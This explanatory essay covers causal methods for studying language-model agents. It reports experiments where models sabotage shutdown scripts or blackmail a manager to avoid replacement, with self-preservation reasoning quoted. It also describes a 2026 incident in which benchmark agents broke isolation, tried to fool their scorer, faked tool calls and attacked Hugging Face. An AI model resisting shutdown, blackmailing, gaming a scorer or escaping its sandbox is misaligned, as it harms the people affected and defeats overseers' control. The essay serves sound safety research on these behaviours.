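In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) replaced the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o with its logical opposite. The agent then wrote the remaining steps and a new answer, and a second model compared this answer with the original. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of mathematics cases. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning on factual questions is mostly "Reasoning Theater" and that the answers come from what the model already knows.

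The evidence is weaker than it appears from these percentages. The paper mentions both 500 queries and an audit of 30 traces, and 30 traces are too few to produce all three figures. An answer can also stay unchanged because the agent corrects the false statement in its reasoning. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often recognised the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view, so in those cases it had evidently taken account of the statement.

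Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that edits of this kind are a poor test because the model would rarely have written the inserted text itself. They compared such edits with resampling, in which the model continues from the same point many times and the researchers select a continuation with the meaning they want. Their main scenario is a simulated office where an email agent learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers took runs in which the agent decided on blackmail, and they inserted sentences that might deter it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

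Selecting runs by what the model happened to write does not bring back confounding. Once the text so far is fixed, the next token depends only on that text and fresh noise, so a given sentence has the same effect whether the model generated it or the analyst pasted it in. In the corridor maze, by contrast, an agent that walked on the right by itself might have misread the cue, so its runs could not replace those of an agent pushed to the right. Resampling and pasting differ only in which sentences they use. "Expresses doubt" covers many wordings, and resampling tests the ones that the model would plausibly produce at that point.

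Macar and colleagues recorded what happened in the text immediately after each insertion, in the blackmail scenario and in one about whistleblowing:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model's reasoning | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
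| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at this point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences about half as often as handwritten ones. In the blackmail scenario, though, it changed its plan only slightly more often in response to them. More often, it acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan, which happened in 21.1% of cases for resampled sentences and 10.7% for handwritten ones. The difference was clearer in the final decisions, where some resampled sentences eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing completely, while edits from the other three sources changed the rates very little. An analyst who had tried only handwritten sentences would have underestimated how much the reasoning affects the model's decisions.

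Removing a sentence is harder than adding one, because the model may express the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea no longer appears, and count the attempts this takes. They compare the decisions in runs without the idea to those in runs with it. They applied this method to four reasoning models, using 20 blackmail runs per model and 100 continuations per sentence.

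Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the decisions. The KL divergence between the distributions of decisions with and without them, which is zero when the two are identical, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The comparison uses only runs in which the idea never returned, so it selects runs partly by what happened after the removal and is not a pure intervention. The researchers stress that an agent could be motivated by self-preservation without its written reasoning showing it.

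A hint can also influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each question they picked a chain of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model continue from there 100 times.

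The model gave the hinted answer more often when more of the original reasoning was kept, even though the hint itself had been removed. The increase was usually gradual, and a reader looking for one false or decisive sentence would not have found it. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, also appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. Khanzadeh's conclusion that reasoning is a façade doesn't fit these cases, because the reasoning text passed on the hint's influence.

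## Testing explanations of an agent's motives by changing the scenario

Suppose a language-model agent disables the script that would have shut it down. Someone who says that it "acted to preserve itself" is making a causal claim, namely that the agent would have behaved differently if its own survival had not been at stake. Other explanations fit the same transcript, but they predict different responses when an analyst changes the scenario:

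| Why the agent resists shutdown | Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Instructions rank shutdown above the task | Agent is told that it will never run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values its own survival | Still resists | Resists if survival matters more to it than instructions | Resists more |
| It has a strong drive to finish tasks | Complies | Resists if the drive is stronger than the instructions | No change |
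| It can't tell which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies | No change |

These predictions don't depend on what the agent writes about its reasons, so an analyst can test them even if the agent never mentions a motive.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research gave language models a set of simple maths problems and, partway through, notified them that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Because the experimenters chose the prompt, this rate estimates an interventional probability, P(sabotage | do(prompt = p)), for one model in one environment. Its Wilson interval runs from 0.70 to 0.86.

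The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". The only models that still sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in some runs were three OpenAI reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time they received the instruction, while Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model can't finish its task after a shutdown. Palisade responded by testing four clearer prompts. The mildest asked the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task, and the strongest added that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's models still often disabled the shutdown script. One of them, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests despite being told to allow it even if the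 task was unfinished.

The experiments also tested a reason the models gave for sabotaging shutdown. When the instruction to allow shutdown was in the user's message, models often reported that they had ignored it in favour of the developer's instructions, which OpenAI trains its models to rank higher. If that were the real reason, moving the instruction into the developer's message should have reduced sabotage, but sabotage increased. Schlatter and colleagues conclude that the stated reason was probably a rationalisation. The result also counts against the view that the models merely lacked a clear order of priority.

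Two further changes tested whether survival was a motive. Replacing "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. A warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again" after a shutdown, increased resistance substantially in every model tested. The researchers caution that this warning is unrealistic and that the models probably took it for fiction.

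In a comment on the Palisade post, a reader suggested that the models behave as if a hidden grader were scoring the episode, as in training on tasks with checkable answers. The reader rewrote the prompt to say that the model would earn points for the user's task unless a shutdown notice arrived, after which only the shutdown would earn points. Across o3, codex-mini and two settings of o4-mini, the models avoided shutdown in 1 of 400 runs. With a line similar to "never run again" added, the figure was 4 of 400, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reader had tuned the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3 is the cleaner test, and it complied in all 200 of its runs.

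### The Google DeepMind follow-up

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* describes a similar experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The model uses a command to request maths problems one at a time and submits all its answers at the end. On the third request, it learns that the next one will shut it down, so complying means losing its work.

| Share of runs in which the model complied | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 runs | o3 and o4-mini, 500 runs |
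|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% | not reported |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% | not reported |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Same, and told that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the answers are submitted | 100% | 100% |

The 93% figure for Gemini is a rate of non-compliance, which the team defined as anything other than an immediate next request, including attempts to submit answers early or look at a file. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two studies' rates measure different outcomes.

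The increase from 84% to 100% also combines two changes. The new prompt ranked shutdown first and told Gemini to keep using the request command, because it had sometimes stopped acting, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the 16% may therefore have been failed attempts to comply. A prompt with only one of the changes would show how much each contributed.

The last row is evidence against a strong preference for survival, because the model still faces a shutdown but no longer has a task to protect. But that row omits the warning about being wiped and replaced, and a model might regard an ordinary shutdown after finishing its work as the normal end of a session. Combining a finished task with permanent deletion would be a harder test. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%.

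The team also tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment, where they raised compliance considerably, but less than the team's wording did. The team concludes that unclear instructions explain the behaviour well, and that results in this environment depend too much on wording for it to measure any mild preference for survival that might remain.

Palisade's researchers replied that they agreed a drive to complete tasks was important and had never attributed the resistance to a general will to survive. They added that some of the models they tested still resisted even when the prompt gave shutdown precedence over all other instructions. They argued that someone can always find a prompt that removes a behaviour, and that it matters how long experimenters searched for one that produces it. They had found shutdown resistance on roughly their second attempt. One safeguard against such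 searching is to fix the wording on one model and then measure its effect on others, as the DeepMind team did when it tested its Gemini prompts on o3 and o4-mini.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as self-preservation. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that an agent which resists shutdown to finish a task is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, because staying switched on helps with almost any task. One of the researchers answered that a goal taken from the prompt is much less dangerous than one the model carries across contexts, because a developer can override the prompted goal with an instruction. Both views fit all the results above. Another commenter proposed replacing the maths task with a goal instilled by fine-tuning, and a member of the DeepMind team expected resistance to be stronger in that case.

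*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems appear to resist shutdown in some situations, but treats it as a separate question whether future systems would resist when the consequences were catastrophic. Palisade later tested more models, and the paper notes that most of the results for twelve of them could be read as evidence against widespread resistance. All the rates given here come from models released in 2025, and newer models would need their own tests.

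### Varying two causes at once

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more changes. Anthropic used one in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), whose scenarios include an office like the one in the blackmail experiments described earlier. It varied whether the agent's goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the company was about to replace the agent. Let r₀ be the blackmail rate with neither, r_C the rate with only the conflict, r_T the rate with only the threat, and r_CT the rate with both. With invented rates of 0, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.80, the calculation is:

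```
effect of threat without conflict   =  r_T − r₀             =  0.30
effect of threat with conflict      =  r_CT − r_C           =  0.60
main effect of threat               =  ½ · (0.30 + 0.60)    =  0.45
interaction                         =  0.60 − 0.30          =  0.30
```

The main effect of the threat is its average effect over the two goal conditions, and the interaction is how much the conflict changes that effect. The same four rates also give the main effect of the conflict, which is 0.35 here. An analyst who had run only the scenario with both causes would have a rate of 0.80 and could not tell how much each cause contributed.

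The scenario with a threat of replacement but no goal conflict is the most informative about self-preservation. According to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in the discussion of the DeepMind post, most models still blackmailed there, even though they had no explicit goal and were told that their replacement shared their goals. Unlike the result in the maths environment, this one can't be explained by a task from the prompt.

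But the analyst controls only the text, not what the agent believes. Some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about their replacement's priorities. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup. The rates are valid estimates of the edited text's effect, much as a medical trial can estimate the effect of prescribing a drug that some patients don't take. They do not show what the agent would have done if it had believed that only its own existence was at stake.

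The threat of replacement also combines the agent's removal with a change at the company. An analyst could separate them by announcing the replacement of a different AI system that the agent has worked with. The agent should still object if it is concerned about the company, but not if it is concerned about itself.

Explicit instructions had less effect in these scenarios than in the maths environment. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, harmful behaviour continued after Anthropic added safety warnings to the prompts.

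The shutdown experiments can be arranged in the same way, with the clarity of the priorities as one factor and permanent deletion as the other. The DeepMind team added deletion only to its clear prompt, where it had no effect. Because the team did not also add it to an unclear prompt, it cannot estimate the main effect of deletion or the interaction. Palisade tested a similar threat with its baseline prompt and found more resistance in every model. Together with the reader's 1 and 4 failures in 400 runs, this suggests an interaction in which the threat matters mostly when the priorities are unclear. The comparison is loose because the wording and models differed between studies.

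We would expect an interaction like this if a model had a weak preference for survival and a much stronger one for following instructions. Full compliance under a clear instruction therefore shows which preference is stronger, but not that the weaker one is absent. A model that treats a dramatic warning as part of a story could also produce this pattern.

### When a change makes the agent suspect a test

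Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It is a serious problem for these experiments because a change to the scenario can affect behaviour in two ways:

```
changed scenario → motive under study → behaviour
changed scenario → suspicion of a test → behaviour
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model resists shutdown in 30% of runs in which it suspects a test and in 5% of the others. It suspects a test in 20% of runs with an ordinary shutdown notice, so it resists in 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10% of them. A warning of permanent deletion sounds contrived, so it raises the share of suspicious runs to 60%. Resistance then rises to 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 20%, although the prospect of deletion does not itself affect the model's behaviour. If the two rates were swapped, so that suspicion made the model less likely to resist, the same warning would reduce resistance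 from 25% to 15%.

Suspecting that a scenario is unreal could plausibly make a model either less or more likely to resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that models showed more self-preservation when they stated in their written reasoning that the situation was real. In the maths environment, suspicion sometimes encouraged resistance because Gemini took the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle. One of the DeepMind researchers compares this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game would assume that the real challenge is to get round the rule.

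The DeepMind team had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify its own reasoning, and people checked a sample. The reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of non-compliant runs when the model had no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 89% when it had been told in advance to allow one.

These figures leave out the runs in which Gemini complied, so they do not show that the instruction made it more suspicious. In the first condition, about 307 of 1,000 runs were both non-compliant and suspicious, and 70 were compliant, so between 31% and 38% of all runs were suspicious. In the second condition, about 142 runs were non-compliant and suspicious, and 840 were compliant, so the overall share could be between 14% and 98%. Classifying the reasoning in the compliant runs too would show whether the instruction changed the model's suspicion as well as its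 priorities.

Even with complete figures, comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones would not isolate the motive. Suspicion arises after the scenario has changed, and whatever makes a model suspicious may also affect how it behaves. Anthropic's comparison by stated belief has the same limitation, because the experimenters did not assign the beliefs.

A factorial design can vary suspicion separately from the threat. The analyst runs the scenario with and without the threat, and in half of each group tells the model that it is being tested. In those runs, the effect of the threat is a controlled direct effect, like the effect of the door when the analyst holds the key fixed, but it applies only to models that have been told about the test. In the other runs, the analyst has to check that the threat did not change how often models suspected a test. Written reasoning may not reveal all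 such suspicion, and finding the rest would require examining the model's internals.

### Motives read from an incident's logs

After a real incident, investigators usually start with records instead of an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified software vulnerability to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. About 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

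Two members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. To study motives, they had agents based on the model GPT-5.6 Sol tag the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment:

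| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifier labelled the scorer as the main motive for around 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for around 30. METR notes that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

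The tags describe agents that joined, so they show how common each stated reason was among joiners. To establish that a reason caused agents to join, the investigators would need to know how likely those agents would have been to join without it. Agents that stayed out may have been just as interested in the scorer, since most of what the group did in the day or so before the attack was try to fool it. The investigators could have compared joiners with agents that stayed out, but over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined, leaving only about fifty for comparison. The average joiner also had between three and four tags, so removing one apparent reason might not have kept an agent out.

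The behaviour of one coordinating agent came closer to a test. The agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in its benchmark, and seemed to lose interest after other agents found no such connection. This fits a practical motive, but the transcript ends shortly afterwards, and METR points out that the agent may have just run out of budget.

The agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but did not rely on flags made this way because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's setup made no such check. To test whether this false belief led to the attack, an investigator could rerun the agents in a sealed simulation and tell half the groups exactly how scoring works. If the agents attacked to learn about the scorer, the informed groups should lose interest in the simulated Hugging Face. If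 curiosity or loyalty to other agents was enough, the informed groups should still attack. The investigator would count each group as a single run because its members influence one another.

METR could not have run this experiment on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and the investigators could not query it. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful under different circumstances. A month earlier, METR had published an outline of what external investigations of such incidents should cover. The outline included that question, as well as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

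METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The tagging agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the perspective of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave misleading accounts. The agents' written reasoning may be more trustworthy than the rest of the record. Agents faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, but a search for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer found none.

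## What behaviour can show about an agent's beliefs and world model

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on a false belief about how their scorer worked. METR knew of this belief because the agents had written it down. When an analyst can see only an agent's actions, several beliefs may explain them equally well, and so may a mechanism with no beliefs.

### Mechanisms that pass the same tests

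As with Ashby's relay networks, no black-box test can separate mechanisms that always behave identically. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore also considered mechanisms that behave differently only after the test has ended. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it to a next state, and its output depends on its current state. Suppose one such machine moves a figure alternately left and right for ever, and another does the same for 1,000 steps and then always moves it left. Only an experimenter who watches for more than 1,000 steps can tell them apart. Moore proved that, for any finite experiment on a machine, there are other machines that would have given the same results but would behave differently in some longer experiment. A finite experiment can still establish how a machine will respond to every input if the experimenter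 knows the largest number of states it could have and the machine can always get from any state to any other.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up each reply in a list. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation up to a certain length, so the machine passes any conversation test within that length. In Block's view, it has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking.

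A common objection is that such a list would be impossibly large. Suppose a maze agent can receive any of four observations at each step. A list with an action for every sequence of up to ten observations needs about 1.4 million entries, and one for sequences of up to a hundred needs about 2 × 10⁶⁰, which is more than any neural network could store separately. An analyst who knows a network's size, and finds that it does well on randomly chosen long sequences, can therefore rule out such a list. The network's size plays the same role as the limit on the number of states in Moore's result.

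Block replied that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, because he wanted to show that intelligence does not consist in behaviour alone. An analyst of real agents can accept this and still use a network's size as evidence about its mechanism, but a black-box test doesn't provide that evidence.

### Predicting choices in a new environment

People often describe a system's behaviour in terms of beliefs without claiming to know its mechanism. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that low temperatures make food scarce. This description helps us anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes. Bellot and colleagues ask how well an analyst who has watched an AI in one environment can use such "as if" beliefs to predict its decisions in another.

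The argument has two main assumptions. The first is that the AI acts as if it had a structural causal model of its surroundings and chose the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The second, called grounding, is that the model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment. The analyst can also observe these results, including the utility, which lies between 0 and 1, but cannot see the AI's model or the true mechanisms behind the results.

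Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and depends partly on blood pressure Z, which is also 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the analyst can tell apart. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the outcome on treatment 0 and then on treatment 1:

| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual outcomes | Outcomes with Z forced to 1, first model | Outcomes with Z forced to 1, second model |
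|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

In training, treatment 1 works better (0.6 against 0.4), so the AI chooses it. Suppose the AI will also treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. For these patients, treatment 1 is still better under the first model (0.8 against 0.2), but treatment 0 is better under the second (0.8 against 0.4). Both models fit the training data perfectly, because they disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5 with Z at 1, and the data include no such patients. The AI may have learned either model, so the analyst can't predict its choice. The causal hierarchy theorem describes the same gap between observation and intervention, but here the gap concerns the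 model inside the AI.

The analyst can still put bounds on the advantage of treatment 1 in the AI's model. Types 1 and 4 normally have Z at 1, and in one of them treatment 1 succeeds where treatment 0 fails, which contributes 0.2 to the advantage. The other three types make up 0.6 of the patients and could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The advantage therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

An analyst can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better under every model that fits the data. Let d* be the decision in question, d the alternative and z the forced value of Z. If the AI has no further information about the patient, the analyst can rule out d* exactly when some d satisfies:

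```
P(Y = 1, Z = z | do(d))  −  P(Y = 1, Z = z | do(d*))  −  (1 − P(Z = z | do(d*)))  >  0
```

The last term covers the worst case, in which d* always succeeds and d always fails in patients who have not been seen with Z = z. The condition is simpler if the treatment does not affect Z. If a share q of training patients had Z = z, and d did better than d* by a margin of a among them, then q × a must be greater than 1 − q. In the example, q is 0.4 and a is 0.5, so q × a is only 0.2, while 1 − q is 0.6. If 80% of patients had had Z = 1, with the same margin, q × a would be 0.4 and 1 − q would be 0.2, so the analyst could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. If z occurred in less than half of the training cases, the analyst cannot rule out any treatment, because a cannot exceed 1.

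Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions, since few real systems would meet them exactly. The table shows the lowest advantage each treatment might have over the other in the AI's model. If one treatment's figure were above zero, the analyst could rule out the other.

| Situation | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | −0.4 | −0.8 |
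| AI's probabilities are slightly wrong (total variation distance up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90% of cases where the measured outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| New population in which 90% have Z at 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |

If the AI learns that something about Z has changed but not what, both figures are −1 regardless of the training data. Experience of several environments helps because each one eliminates some of the models the AI might have.

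Behaviour cannot reveal some of an agent's beliefs, even about the environment it was trained in. Bellot and colleagues say that an AI intends to be fair if, according to its world model, each decision would have had the same expected outcome for a person had they belonged to a different group. Suppose people in one group have an average outcome of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI might believe that belonging to the other group would have changed this by anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero and is always one unit wide, so behaviour can show neither that the AI intends to be unfair nor that it is close to being fair.

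The AI's view of harm is easier to determine. Harm means the share of people who would have done well under the other decision but do badly under this one. Given only the success rates, 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.6 for treatment 1, treatment 1 could harm between 0% and 40% of patients compared with treatment 0. These limits follow from the definition. The paper's general formula gives the same limits here, but it can't be right, because it implies that everyone is harmed when both treatments always succeed.

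All these limits apply to an analyst who has to predict the AI's decision without testing it in the new environment. With a simulator, the analyst can give the AI records of patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it chooses. The simulator doesn't need to model how the patients would fare, because the AI chooses before the outcome. If the AI chooses treatment 1, it can't be using the second model. The limits matter most for changes that nobody has thought to simulate or that a simulator can't reproduce.

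### Reading transition probabilities from an agent's choices

The medical AI had one goal in one environment. The behaviour of an agent that accepts many different goals reveals much more about its world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the probability of each next state for every state and action. It proves that the policy of a sufficiently competent agent of this kind determines these probabilities to within a known error.

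The agents pursue goals made of several sub-goals in a fixed order, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal's depth is its number of sub-goals. Goals can also offer alternatives, any one of which counts as success. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent can see the whole state and never acts at random.

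To find a transition probability, the analyst gives the agent an either-or goal. In an invented example, a robot can press a worn button that opens a door with probability 0.3, and the door closes again afterwards. The analyst gives the robot this choice:

- Start with a step to the left, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times.
- Start with a step to the right, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times.

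The first step doesn't affect the door and only shows which alternative the robot has chosen. The probabilities of success follow from the binomial distribution:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

If the robot always picks the better alternative, it steps right for k = 2 and left for k = 3. From these two choices, the analyst can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. The robot has not yet touched the button, so this information comes entirely from its policy.

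A less reliable robot may switch at a different point. With a failure rate of 0.1, the robot can choose the worse alternative only if that alternative has at least 90% of the better one's chance of success, which is not true for any k here. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could choose either alternative at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. It might then switch one step early, which would lower the analyst's estimate.

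More presses make the estimate more precise. Each press requires two sub-goals, one for reaching the button and pressing it and one for the result, and the opening step adds another. Ten presses therefore need a goal of depth 21. For an agent that is competent at goals up to depth n, the error in estimating a transition probability p is at most:

```
√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.105 at depth 51 (25 presses) and 0.033 at depth 501 (250 presses). With δ = 0, it gives the standard error from watching the same number of real presses. Even for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 501.

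The formula is less informative about rare transitions. If the door opened once in a thousand presses, the error bound at depth 501 with δ = 0.1 would be 0.002, twice the probability of the door opening. An agent can be highly competent by this standard without having learned that such a transition exists, even if it leads into lava.

The analyst also needs many queries. Halving the range of k with each query takes about eight queries for 250 presses. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so recovering the whole model would take about 16,000 queries. The agent must also be able to accept either-or goals, which the maze agents of Déletang and colleagues can't do because they pursue a single fixed reward.

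### Agents that plan only one step ahead

However, Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of a short-sighted agent, one that pursues only goals it must achieve on the next step, places no limit on what any transition probability could be. This holds even if the agent is optimal.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Every policy a short-sighted agent might have is therefore compatible with every possible value of a given transition probability. A preference for one action shows that the agent's target is at least as likely after that action as after the others. But the agent would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Goals with repeated attempts are informative because they make the agent compare a number of successes with a number of failures,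 and the result of that comparison depends on the size of the probability.

### How well the extraction works

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then queried the agents and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones:

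| Average error, by maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The method still worked well for the agents with more training, because they did well on average.

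Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 hardly improved the estimates, probably because the agents' own knowledge was imperfect. In 10,000 random steps, an agent would see each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 samples gives an average error of about 0.03, almost exactly the error that remains in the table. The queries therefore seem to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes.

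These agents were also an easy case. Each learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it, although the extraction program had no access to that model. The experiment therefore confirms that queries can recover a world model known to be there, but it doesn't test the more surprising claim that the method would also work on an agent trained without any explicit model.

### Random policies and partial observation

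The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and sees the whole state, which excludes many real agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For a random policy, the analyst looks for the value of k at which the more probable first step changes. The error bound is somewhat larger than for an agent that never acts at random. With p = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is 0.19 instead of 0.105 for 25 attempts, and 0.046 instead of 0.033 for 250.

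The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two alternatives, and then pursues its choice as well as possible, has at least half the best possible chance of success. Its first step reveals nothing about the environment. Anyone testing a random agent without access to its action probabilities also has to repeat each query many times to see which first step is more common.

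Under partial observation, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the either-or goals require knowledge of the transition probability only at the first step, when the agent makes its choice. After that, they require almost no skill. They have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the right state and take the right action as often as it needs to.

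The goals also refer to the true states, which the agent can't see, so it may achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent for which all states look alike could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an analyst could recover in less extreme cases. He also suggests that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

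Cifuentes's third extension makes the queries much simpler. Written out in full, the choice between "at most k" and "more than k" openings in 25 presses covers all of the more than 33 million possible sequences of results. His queries compare only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. In the example with the door, one opening has a probability of 0.3, three failures in a row 0.7³ = 0.343, and four failures in a row 0.7⁴ = 0.240. The robot should therefore prefer three failures to one opening, and one opening to four failures. Those two choices alone show that the probability of an opening is between 0.276 and 0.318. Richens and colleagues used similar queries in their experiments. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

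### Agents that adapt to changed environments

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem about agents that keep one goal while the environment changes. It assumes that an analyst knows an agent's policy after each of a large set of interventions on the environment. If these policies are all optimal, then for almost all decision problems of the kind it considers, the analyst can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. The analyst does this by mixing interventions in different proportions and noting the proportion at which the agent changes its decision. If the policies are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may leave out weak causal links.

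The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying images, so it doesn't apply to an agent that moves through a maze. It also relies on knowing the AI's choices after someone has changed Z. That evidence was missing in the medical example, and it would have let the analyst distinguish the two models.

Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose the state consists of two variables that change together at each step. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they are usually compatible with either variable causing the other. An agent that has to adapt to an intervention on one of them needs to know which causes which.

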